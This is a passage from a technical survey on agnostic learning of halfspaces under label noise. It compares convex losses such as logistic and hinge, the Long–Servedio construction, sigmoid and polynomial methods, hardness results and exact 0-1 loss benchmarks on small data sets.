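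The argument with two opposite tails goes back to *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2006; journal version 2008). On a sphere the tails become two opposite caps, which leads to the OPT·√log(1/OPT) bound for averaging mentioned earlier. Their version of averaging uses only the inputs labelled +1, which gives the same direction when the inputs have mean zero. It needs about d²/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor. They remark that their general analysis of polynomial regression would guarantee only a constant error here, however small OPT is.

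### Random flips

Now suppose that a halfspace u produces every label y* and that each label then flips independently with the same probability, the noise rate η < 1/2. The best halfspace is still u, and OPT = η. A classifier that disagrees with y* on a fraction c of the inputs has error η + (1 − 2η)c, so its gap to OPT is (1 − 2η)c.

For the logistic loss, a flip replaces ℓ(z) by ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. The noisy risk is therefore

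F(w) = E[ℓ(y*(w·x))] + η·w·E[y*x].

The first term is the risk on clean labels, which keeps falling as a correct w gets longer. The second is a linear penalty that grows with the length of w. This penalty is smaller when w is at a large angle to E[y*x], which need not point in the direction of u.

The penalty does not increase the error if the distribution of inputs stays the same when every component perpendicular to u changes sign. Then w and its mirror image have the same risk, and by convexity their midpoint, which lies on the axis of u, has a risk no higher. This holds for every convex loss. Since E[yx] = (1 − 2η)E[y*x] points along u, the minimiser points along u rather than −u. Rescaling the coordinates extends the result to Gaussian inputs with any covariance. Logistic regression then has error exactly OPT, even if 40% of the labels are wrong (own calculation). With adversarial flips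 at OPT = 0.01, its error could be 2.9 times OPT.

Without symmetry, random label flips can do as much harm as adversarial ones. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate a theorem they first published in 2008. It covers losses, such as the logistic and exponential, that are convex, decreasing and continuously differentiable, with a negative slope at zero and a limit of zero at infinity. For every such loss and every noise rate η between 0 and 1/2, there is a distribution on three inputs in the unit disk for which some halfspace classifies all clean labels correctly with a margin, but the minimiser of the loss on the noisy labels gets half of the clean ones wrong.

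Three inputs from the 2021 paper illustrate the effect. All have the clean label +1:

- (1, 0), with probability 1/4;
- (γ, √(1 − γ²)), with probability 1/4;
- (γ, −2γ), with probability 1/2.

The vector u = (1, 0) classifies all three inputs correctly, with margin γ. The input (γ, −2γ) is critical because it is so close to the origin. Only a long weight vector can give it a score far from zero, and it has little influence on the gradient although it makes up half of the data. The input (γ, √(1 − γ²)) has length 1 and increases the second coordinate of w, which lowers the score of the critical input.

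With clean labels, the logistic loss has no finite minimizer, and gradient descent eventually classifies all three inputs correctly. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the penalty stops w at about (2.40, 1.83), where the critical input has a score of −0.025. The classifier's error is then 50%, compared with an OPT of 10% (own calculation).

The losses tolerate very different amounts of noise on these inputs. The last column gives the flip rate above which the minimiser mislabels the critical input, again for γ = 0.02 (own calculation).

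| Loss | With clean labels | Flip rate at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | all correct | 3.8% |
| Logistic | all correct | 2.5% |
| Exponential | all correct | 0.04% |
| Squared | half wrong | fails without noise |
| Linear, length limited | half wrong | fails without noise |

The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss because it has a kink, but the hinge loss also fails here. The first three losses rank as they did in the worst case with a margin, and for a similar reason, since the exponential loss is the largest of the three when an input with a large norm has a flipped label. The theorem is compatible with the margin bound (1 + 1/γ)ν. Here ν is at most η, so the hinge loss does not fail if η is small enough compared with γ, but the theorem allows γ to be too small for this to hold.

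### Is convexity to blame?

Long and Servedio's result came to be seen as evidence against convex losses. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects later descriptions of it, including one that calls methods based on a convex potential "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". Several of these descriptions omit the condition that the classifier is a linear combination of given features.

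That condition is essential. Random flips with η < 1/2 do not change which label is more probable, so a calibrated loss recovers y* at every input, including the three above, if the score at each input can be chosen freely (own calculation). *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) noted that it was unclear whether the weakness came from the loss, the algorithm or their combination. For the three inputs, it comes from combining the loss with linear scores.

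One response was to look for a convex loss whose minimiser doesn't change under random label flips. In 2015, van Rooyen and co-authors proposed the "unhinged" loss 1 − z, which is the linear loss plus a constant. Flips at rate η multiply E[yx] by 1 − 2η but leave its direction unchanged, so the minimiser in a ball of fixed radius stays the same. Van Rooyen and co-authors also showed that, among convex losses that may take negative values, only this one has a stronger form of this robustness.

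Long and Servedio replied with the three inputs above. For every γ below 0.0901, the average of the inputs gives the critical input a negative score, so minimizing the unhinged loss misclassifies half of the data even when no labels are flipped. The loss is robust only in the sense that label noise doesn't increase this error. As the table shows, the squared loss also produces errors on clean data that label noise doesn't increase.

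Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. They relate this to naive Bayes classification, which the unhinged loss resembles when each class is a spherical Gaussian. Such data are symmetric about the line through the two class means, so averaging finds the right direction.

Another response was to use a non-convex potential. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) tests a boosting method of this kind on a version of the problem with 21 features of ±1, where a majority vote over the features is the best rule. In a quarter of the examples, every feature agrees with the label. In others, only 11 of the 21 do, so the majority vote is right by one vote. After label noise is added, a convex loss puts large weights on the mislabelled examples with large margins and only a small weight on each example that the majority vote gets right by one vote.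 *Composite Binary Losses* describes the non-convex method as very insensitive to label noise on a variant of this task.

### Noise that varies with the input

Bounded noise, where the flip probability may vary with the input up to a limit η < 1/2, lies between random and adversarial flips. The earlier lower bound of order η/γ relied on inputs close to the boundary, but noise that varies with the input creates a gap even when the inputs are symmetric.

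*Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* shows this for averaging, on any marginal whose density depends only on the distance from the origin. Let u = (1, 0), and flip labels with probability η where the two coordinates have opposite signs. The other two quadrants stay clean. In the noisy quadrants, a correct label pulls the average downwards, and in the clean ones it pulls the average upwards. The noise weakens only the downward pull, so the average turns upwards by

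θ = arctan(η/(1 − η)).

Because the marginal is symmetric, the logistic and squared losses give the same direction. With η = 0.1, the tilt is 6.3 degrees, OPT is 5% and the error of logistic regression is 7.8%. If the labels in all four quadrants flipped with probability 0.1, both OPT and the error would be 10%. Removing the noise from half of the data therefore halves OPT but lowers the error by only about a fifth. As η goes to zero, the error approaches 1.64 times OPT (own calculation).

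Bounding the flip rate does not limit the ratio of error to OPT. On Gaussian inputs, the adversary can flip labels at rate η on the far inputs that turn the average most, and flip no others. If these inputs have probability p, then OPT = ηp, and both the tilt and OPT are about η times what they would be if all of those labels flipped. The ratio is therefore about the same as for an unrestricted adversary with OPT = p. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.0001, OPT is 0.00001 and the error is 4.2 times OPT. An unrestricted adversary with the same OPT reaches a ratio of 4.6 (own calculation).

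The hinge loss needs a separate construction because its minimiser need not follow the average. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* gives one with inputs uniform on the unit disk. It compares u with a vector w at a small angle to u and adds noise in two regions: where the two halfspaces disagree, and where they agree but the input is closer to the boundary of w than to that of u. A flipped label adds more hinge loss the further the input is from the boundary, so w has lower loss than u in the second region. The inputs closer to the boundary of u have no noise, so nothing offsets this advantage.

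With a suitable angle between u and w, this produces the constant excess error mentioned earlier, even though the marginal is about as regular as possible. The excess may be small, because its size depends on the noise limit and the scaling of the loss.

### When wrong labels do almost no harm

All the examples so far have a few influential inputs, inputs close to the boundary, or both. Talwar's two conditions exclude both problems by requiring that the wrong labels largely cancel out and that nearly every clean input has other inputs with similar scores.

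The three inputs of Long and Servedio illustrate these conditions. With γ = 0.02, half of the data sit at the critical input, so it has many examples near it. But the flipped labels do not cancel, because the two long inputs both have positive coordinates and their sum has a length of about 0.36ηn for n examples. Talwar's lemma guarantees that the hinge minimiser classifies the critical input correctly for flip rates up to 2.7%, which is close to the actual limit of 3.8% (own calculation).

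Both conditions are easier to meet in high dimension, where the hinge loss tolerates a constant fraction of wrong labels on log-concave mixtures with a margin. It tolerates slightly more random flips than adversarial ones, because an adversary can pick inputs that point in similar directions. The limit depends on γ√d for random flips and on γ√d/log(γ√d) for adversarial flips, and never exceeds a third in either case.

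The margin explains why this tolerance is consistent with the lower bound on Gaussian inputs, where an adversary with a tiny OPT already causes a gap. Under a Gaussian marginal, a halfspace tilted from u by 0.5 radians, which is a very large tilt, disagrees with u on 16% of the inputs. If all inputs within three standard deviations of the boundary of u are removed, an input must lie at least 5.5 standard deviations out in the direction of the tilt to end up on the wrong side of the tilted boundary. That happens to about one input in 50 million (own calculation). The wrong labels still tilt the classifier just as before, but the tilt changes its predictions on almost no inputs.

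Talwar measures the error on clean labels, which can be far below the fraction of wrong labels in the training data. If the test labels contain the same noise, the error exceeds the noise rate by at most the clean error. The proof works for any weight vector where the gradient is small enough, so gradient descent can stop before it reaches an exact minimiser. The condition on neighbouring scores has to hold only in the direction of the trained vector, and Talwar suggests checking it on a clean validation set. A learner with such a set could also use it to measure the classifier's error directly.

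## Methods that come closer to the best halfspace, and measured gaps

Minimising a convex loss over all weight vectors cannot guarantee an error of O(OPT), even on Gaussian inputs. Some fast algorithms have better guarantees because they add a second training phase or use a bounded loss. Slower algorithms reach OPT + ε by fitting polynomials. For small data sets, one can compute the best halfspace exactly and count how many extra mistakes logistic regression makes.

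### A second phase with the perceptron loss

By the angle argument, minimising the perceptron loss max(0, −z) on bounded, well-behaved inputs gives a direction within order OPT of the best halfspace's unit vector u, provided that w cannot shrink towards zero. Ji and colleagues ensure this in two phases:

1. Run projected gradient descent on the logistic loss and scale the result to a unit vector v. On bounded inputs, the angle between v and u is of order √(OPT + ε).
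2. Start at w = v and run stochastic gradient descent on the perceptron loss, keeping w·v ≥ 1. Each step draws a fresh example. If w classifies it correctly, w stays the same. Otherwise the step adds ηyx to w and then, if w·v has dropped below 1, adds enough of v to bring it back to 1.

The constraint is linear and keeps the length of w at 1 or more. But u itself is usually not allowed, because u·v is the cosine of the angle θ₀ between them. The shortest allowed multiple of u has length 1/cos θ₀, or about 1 + θ₀²/2. The perceptron loss is proportional to the length of w, and u has a perceptron risk of at most B_X·OPT, so the extra length costs at most about B_X·OPT·θ₀²/2. With this cost included, the angle θ between u and the constrained minimiser satisfies

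cθ² ≤ B_X·OPT·(θ + θ₀²/2),

where c is the constant from the angle argument. If θ₀ is of order √OPT, then θ is of order OPT. If v were only within 45 degrees of u, the same inequality would give √OPT. The first phase is therefore just accurate enough for the second (own calculation).

On the four-part distribution Q with OPT = 0.01, the constrained minimiser has an error of 2.2%, compared with 4.3% for logistic regression alone. At OPT = 0.0001, the second phase lowers the error from 0.28% to 0.021% (own calculation).

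The surrogate risk must be accurate to order (OPT + ε)² to bring the angle down to order OPT + ε. A standard analysis would need about 1/ε⁴ examples for this, but Ji and colleagues need only about 1/ε². They need fewer because only misclassified examples change w, which makes the steps less noisy as the error falls, and because the second phase starts close to its target. For sub-exponential inputs, the method uses Õ(d/ε²) examples and has error O(OPT·log(1/OPT)) + ε.

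The theorem bounds the expected error of the best iterate in the second phase, so the learner still has to find that iterate. Testing all T iterates on about log(T)/ε² held-out examples is enough (own calculation).

### A bounded loss on the unit sphere

Diakonikolas and colleagues give up convexity. They minimise

L_σ(w) = E[1/(1 + e^(z/σ))], with z = y(w·x) and ‖w‖ = 1,

by stochastic gradient descent, rescaling w to unit length after every step. The loss is close to 0 for inputs that w classifies correctly by much more than σ and close to 1 for inputs that it misclassifies by much more than σ. As the width σ shrinks, it approaches the zero-one loss.

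With the sigmoid loss, an example's weight in the gradient is at most e^(−|w·x|/σ)/σ, whether or not w classifies it correctly, so only inputs within a few σ of the current boundary have much influence. With a convex loss, wrong labels far from the boundary have the most influence. In the previous section's Gaussian example, they raise the logistic minimiser's error to 2.6 times OPT at OPT = 0.01. On the same data, the sigmoid loss with σ = 0.1 has a stationary point 0.0034 radians from u, with an error of 1.1 times OPT (own calculation).

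But σ must not be too small. On Gaussian inputs, if a vector w is at right angles to u, the correct labels near w's boundary pull it towards u. For small σ, an adversary can cancel this pull by flipping labels within 1.8σ of the boundary, with a total probability of about 0.57σ. The gradient at w is then zero, although w has an error of about 50%. With OPT = 0.01, this can happen at any σ below about 0.0175 (own calculation).

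The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues compares the two pulls on a vector at angle θ from u, using the constants U and R of a well-behaved marginal:

- the correct labels pull towards u with strength at least R²/(16U) − 2Uσ²/sin²θ;
- the flipped labels change this by at most 2√(2U·OPT/σ).

If σ is a large enough multiple of OPT, the second quantity is smaller than the first unless w lies within order σ of u or −u. Every stationary point is therefore close to u or −u, and setting σ to a suitable multiple of OPT gives error O(OPT). The O(OPT) bound also holds for heavy-tailed marginals, where minimizing a convex loss can give error of order OPT^(1−1/s), whichever convex loss is used.

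Since the learner does not know OPT, it tries about log(1/ε) widths and keeps the candidate with the fewest mistakes on fresh examples. The whole procedure uses Õ(d/ε⁴) examples. On Gaussian inputs, the published proof gives a constant of about two billion in the O(OPT) bound (own calculation). The example above suggests that the method does far better in practice than this constant implies.

Earlier algorithms used a technique called localisation, which trains in rounds, each time minimising a convex loss on only the inputs close to the current boundary. In 2014, Awasthi, Balcan and Long used it to reach an error of O(OPT) + ε for isotropic log-concave marginals, where the best earlier polynomial-time guarantee was of order OPT^(1/3). Ji and colleagues note that such methods solve about log(1/OPT) minimisation problems, while their own method solves two.

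### Boundaries away from the origin

The methods above assume that the best halfspace is homogeneous. If its boundary can lie anywhere, one side may have only a small probability p. If a learner focuses on that side, the noise rate there may be OPT/p instead of OPT.

Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, solves this problem for every log-concave marginal that has a density. The algorithm outputs a single halfspace with a threshold and error at most C·OPT + ε, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Previously, efficient algorithms had guarantees of this form for arbitrary thresholds only on Gaussian inputs, and a weaker square-root type of guarantee on isotropic log-concave ones. The algorithm works in four steps:

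1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the inputs on the rare side, with a method that tolerates some wrong labels, and use them to rescale each input to a vector Z.
2. Minimise E[max(0, 1 + a·Z)] over vectors a. This is a convex loss that does not use the labels. With exact estimates its minimum is p, which the best halfspace attains.
3. Use the result to choose a larger region, with probability a constant multiple of p, in which both sides of the best halfspace make up a constant fraction of the inputs.
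4. Shift the origin towards the boundary, trying several positions, and run the sigmoid method inside this region.

The last part of the proof shows that if the trained halfspace and the best halfspace disagree on a small fraction of the region, they disagree over all inputs with probability at most a constant times p times that fraction. The factor p cancels the 1/p in the noise rate. For example, with p = 0.01, OPT = 0.0001 and a region of probability 0.1, the noise rate in the region is at most 0.1%. If the two halfspaces disagree on 0.5% of the region, their overall disagreement is at most a constant times 0.00005. When p is at most a few times OPT, giving every input the same label already has error of order OPT (own calculation).

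### Reaching OPT + ε with polynomials

Reaching an error of OPT + ε takes much more computation. The standard method is the polynomial regression of Kalai and colleagues, which *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) also uses. The method fits a polynomial P of degree k by minimising the average of |P(x) − y|, then labels x by whether P(x) exceeds a threshold.

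To prove this, let h be the best halfspace, with values ±1, and suppose that some polynomial of degree k is within ε of h on average. Since h and y differ by 2 wherever h is wrong, this polynomial has an average loss of at most 2·OPT + ε, and the fitted P does at least as well. If the threshold is chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the probability of a mistake at x is at most |P(x) − y|/2. Some threshold therefore gives an error of at most OPT + ε/2.

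This loss is also convex. It works because polynomials can closely approximate the best halfspace's ±1 scores, while linear functions cannot. On Gaussian inputs, this takes a degree of order 1/ε². With ten features and ε = 0.1, a polynomial of degree 100 has 47 trillion coefficients (own calculation). The resulting classifier is not a halfspace.

*Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* gets a halfspace out of such a polynomial in three steps:

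1. Fit a polynomial P of degree about 1/ε² by minimising the logistic loss of yP(x) plus two penalties. One is proportional to E[P(x)²]. The other is proportional to the trace of A^(1/2), where A = E[∇P(x)∇P(x)ᵀ] is a matrix that measures how much P varies in each direction.
2. Keep only the directions in which P varies noticeably. These are the eigenvectors of A with eigenvalues above a constant times ε², and they span a subspace S.
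3. Discard P, go through a fine grid of halfspaces whose weight vectors lie in S, and choose the one with the fewest mistakes on fresh examples.

The zero-gradient condition for the objective shows why S is enough. For the logistic loss, it implies that the labels and a fixed function of P(x) have the same correlation with any polynomial of degree k, up to a small term from the trace penalty. Polynomials approximate halfspaces, so the two correlations are also nearly equal for halfspaces. A halfspace's error therefore depends almost entirely on its correlation with that function. Since P hardly varies along directions outside S, averaging the best halfspace over those directions changes this correlation very little. The average is a mixture of halfspaces with weight vectors in S, so at least one of them must be nearly as good as the best halfspace (own calculation).

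The trace penalty keeps S small. The zero polynomial has an objective of log 2, so the penalty cannot exceed about log 2 at the minimum. Its coefficient is of order ε^(3/2), which limits the trace to order ε^(−3/2). Each direction in S contributes at least order ε to the trace, so S has at most order ε^(−5/2) dimensions (own calculation). The total running time is

d^(O(1/ε²)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε^2.5)).

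The best previous algorithm of this kind took time d^(O(1/ε⁴)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε⁶)). It used the squared loss, which requires a polynomial of degree 1/ε⁴. The logistic loss grows only linearly, so a polynomial that is close to the halfspace on average is enough, even if its squared error is larger. Neither algorithm is practical. At ε = 0.1, with all constants set to one, S can have 316 dimensions and the grid contains about 10^316 halfspaces (own calculation).

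### What computational hardness rules out

Kou and Meka recall that, with no assumption on the inputs, it is NP-hard even to find a halfspace with an error slightly below 50% when OPT is close to zero. This holds both for real-valued inputs and on the hypercube. Unless P = NP, no fast method that outputs a halfspace can therefore guarantee a small error whenever OPT is small. This includes gradient descent with any loss, convex or not. Daniely (2016) extended the hardness to learners that may output any classifier, under an assumption about average-case problems.

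This hardness arises only in high dimension. For a fixed number of features, an exact search takes polynomial time. On the four points, comparing w = 1 with w = −1 is enough to find the best classifier, so computational hardness does not explain why convex losses fail there.

For Gaussian inputs, the hardness results concern only the guarantee OPT + ε. Any statistical query algorithm for this guarantee needs time d^(Ω(1/ε²)), which matches the dependence on d above. A statistical query algorithm uses the data only through averages of functions it chooses and must tolerate small errors in those averages. Gradient descent with large batches is such an algorithm because each coordinate of the gradient is an average of this kind. Changing the loss or the step size therefore cannot make it reach OPT + ε quickly for every choice of labels. Other lower bounds, based on cryptographic assumptions,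 are not limited to statistical query algorithms.

These results do not rule out an error of O(OPT) + ε, which the sigmoid method achieves in polynomial time, or of (1 + η)OPT + ε. Daniely achieved the second bound in 2015 with a classifier that is not a halfspace, and a 2021 algorithm achieves it with a halfspace on Gaussian inputs. Both take polynomial time for any fixed η, but the time must grow quickly as η shrinks. Since OPT is at most 1/2, (1 + η)OPT is at most OPT + η/2, so the lower bound for OPT + ε implies that statistical query algorithms need at least d^(Ω(1/η²)) time (own calculation).

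For uniform inputs on the hypercube, polynomial regression reaches OPT + ε in time d^(Õ(1/ε²)). Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite strong evidence that this running time is optimal, since an exponent of 1/ε^(2−β), for some constant β > 0, would give faster algorithms for learning parities with noise, a well-studied hard problem. Localisation does not work on the hypercube because it relies on narrow bands around a boundary having small probability.

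An algorithm from 2014 can have a better error bound than the OPT^(1/25) + ε of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Its bound is 2^(−Ω(∛log(1/OPT))) + ε, and it runs in slightly more than polynomial time, poly(d)·2^(O(log³(1/ε))). If all constants are one and logarithms are base 2, the older bound is 0.15 at OPT = 10⁻⁶ and the newer one is 0.58. Under these assumptions, the newer bound is smaller only when OPT is below 2⁻¹²⁵ (own calculation).

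Kou and Meka weaken the benchmark instead. Their learner competes with the error of the best halfspace when each input bit is flipped with a small probability σ. For many distributions on the hypercube, learning then takes time polynomial in d when σ and ε are fixed. But the benchmark can be far above OPT. For example, if the labels are a majority vote over many uniform bits, OPT is zero, but flipping each bit with probability 1% changes the vote on about 6% of inputs (own calculation).

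### Computing the best halfspace exactly

When the number of features d is small, one can find the halfspace with the fewest training mistakes by brute force. Any halfspace can be shifted and turned until its boundary touches d of the n data points, without any other point changing sides, so it is enough to check the hyperplanes through every set of d points. Nguyen and Sanner (2013) based a search on this observation in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*. He and Little (2023) proved it for points in general position in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, and built an algorithm that takes time of order n^(d+1) for fixed d.

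With 502 points and four features, there are 2.6 billion hyperplanes to check. With 768 points and eight features, there are about 3 × 10¹⁸, and checking them at a billion per second would take 90 years (own calculation). The exact results are therefore limited to small problems.

He and Little compare the exact optimum with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights, and with logistic regression. The table gives the error rates in percent, with test errors averaged over five-fold cross-validation. The data sets come from the UCI repository and are listed under He and Little's abbreviations.

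| Data set | n | d | Exact, training | SVM, training | Logistic, training | Exact, test | SVM, test | Logistic, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA | 283 | 3 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 25.6 | 28.8 | 27.7 |
| CA | 72 | 5 | 19.4 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 38.7 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| CR | 89 | 6 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 17.8 |
| VP | 704 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| BT | 502 | 4 | 21.3 | 25.5 | 24.5 | 25.9 | 27.3 | 26.7 |
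| SP | 975 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

On the training data, logistic regression makes between 1.07 and 2.25 times as many mistakes as the best halfspace. The largest ratio comes from a data set of only 89 points, where logistic regression makes nine mistakes and the best halfspace makes four (own calculation).

Part of this gap is overfitting by the exact method. In cross-validation on HA, CA, CR and BT, it beats logistic regression by 3.4 to 5.3 percentage points on the training data but by only 0.8 to 2.7 points on the test data (own calculation). He and Little conclude that the exact solution does not necessarily overfit, and it does indeed beat logistic regression on the test data for all six data sets. However, the SVM does better than the exact method on CR, and on the smaller data sets test accuracy varies between folds by more than most of these differences.

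Training and test error also give a rough range for OPT. On average, the smallest training error is at most OPT, and the test error of any trained halfspace is at least OPT. On HA, this puts OPT between about 22.6% and 25.6%, so logistic regression's test error of 27.7% is roughly 2 to 5 percentage points above it. On CA, the range is 18% to 39%, which is too wide to be useful (own calculation).

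He and Little also report results for a larger data set, Ai4i, with 10,000 points and six features. A full search would check about 10²¹ hyperplanes, so their solution is presumably not a proven optimum. It still has a test error of 2.6%, compared with 3.1% for logistic regression and 3.4% for the SVM. Logistic regression therefore makes about 50 more mistakes over the 10,000 test predictions (own calculation).

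### The effect of outliers

Nguyen and Sanner studied data sets with more features. They stopped their exact searches after 300 seconds, so the fewest mistakes they found may be above the optimum, and the true training gaps may be larger. They also ran each comparison with 10% added noise. The added points were spread uniformly over twice the range of the data in every dimension, and all had the same label. In the table, the first four result columns show the number of training mistakes, and the last two show the percent test error on the noisy data.

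| Data set | n | d | Logistic | Fewest found | Logistic, noisy | Fewest found, noisy | Logistic, test | Sigmoid, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 683 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 51 | 39 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Liver | 345 | 6 | 99 | 89 | 152 | 102 | 45.3 | 40.9 |
| Cmc | 1473 | 9 | 468 | 418 | 585 | 504 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Heart | 270 | 13 | 39 | 25 | 54 | 42 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Indian | 583 | 10 | 154 | 146 | 188 | 178 | 27.1 | 26.4 |
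| Pima | 768 | 8 | 166 | 156 | 230 | 194 | 28.8 | 25.7 |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 | 28.1 | 27.7 |

The SVM's number of training mistakes is within five of logistic regression's in every row. The sigmoid method in the last column minimises nearly the same loss that Diakonikolas and colleagues use. It starts from the SVM solution with a wide sigmoid and narrows the sigmoid in stages, but it does not fix the length of w and has no guarantee.

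This kind of noise includes many points far from the rest of the data, and such points strongly influence a convex loss. The sigmoid method had a lower test error than logistic regression on five of the seven noisy data sets, by up to 4.4 points. On the original data, it made fewer training mistakes, but Nguyen and Sanner report that it did only about as well as logistic regression and the SVM on held-out data.

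In a two-dimensional example with 300 points, 10% of them outliers, the best halfspace makes 39 mistakes. Least squares, logistic regression and the SVM each make at least 61.

*Deep-ICE* (2025) tests whether fewer training mistakes lead to fewer test mistakes. It enumerates every way a hyperplane can split the training data with fewer mistakes than the SVM makes. One data set had about 8,900 such splits on average, and between 61% and 69% of them also beat the SVM on the test data, depending on which hyperplane represents each split. The Voicepath data had about 124 such splits, and only 44% of them beat the SVM on the test data (all percentages are our own calculations). A lower training error is therefore weak evidence of a lower test error on data sets of this size.

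An exact comparison with the best halfspace is not feasible for data with hundreds of features. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) uses data sets with up to 3,140 points and 260 features and finds that a local solution of an SVM with the zero-one loss can classify better than the usual SVM for some penalty settings. Because these solutions are only local optima, the comparison does not measure how far either method is from the best halfspace.
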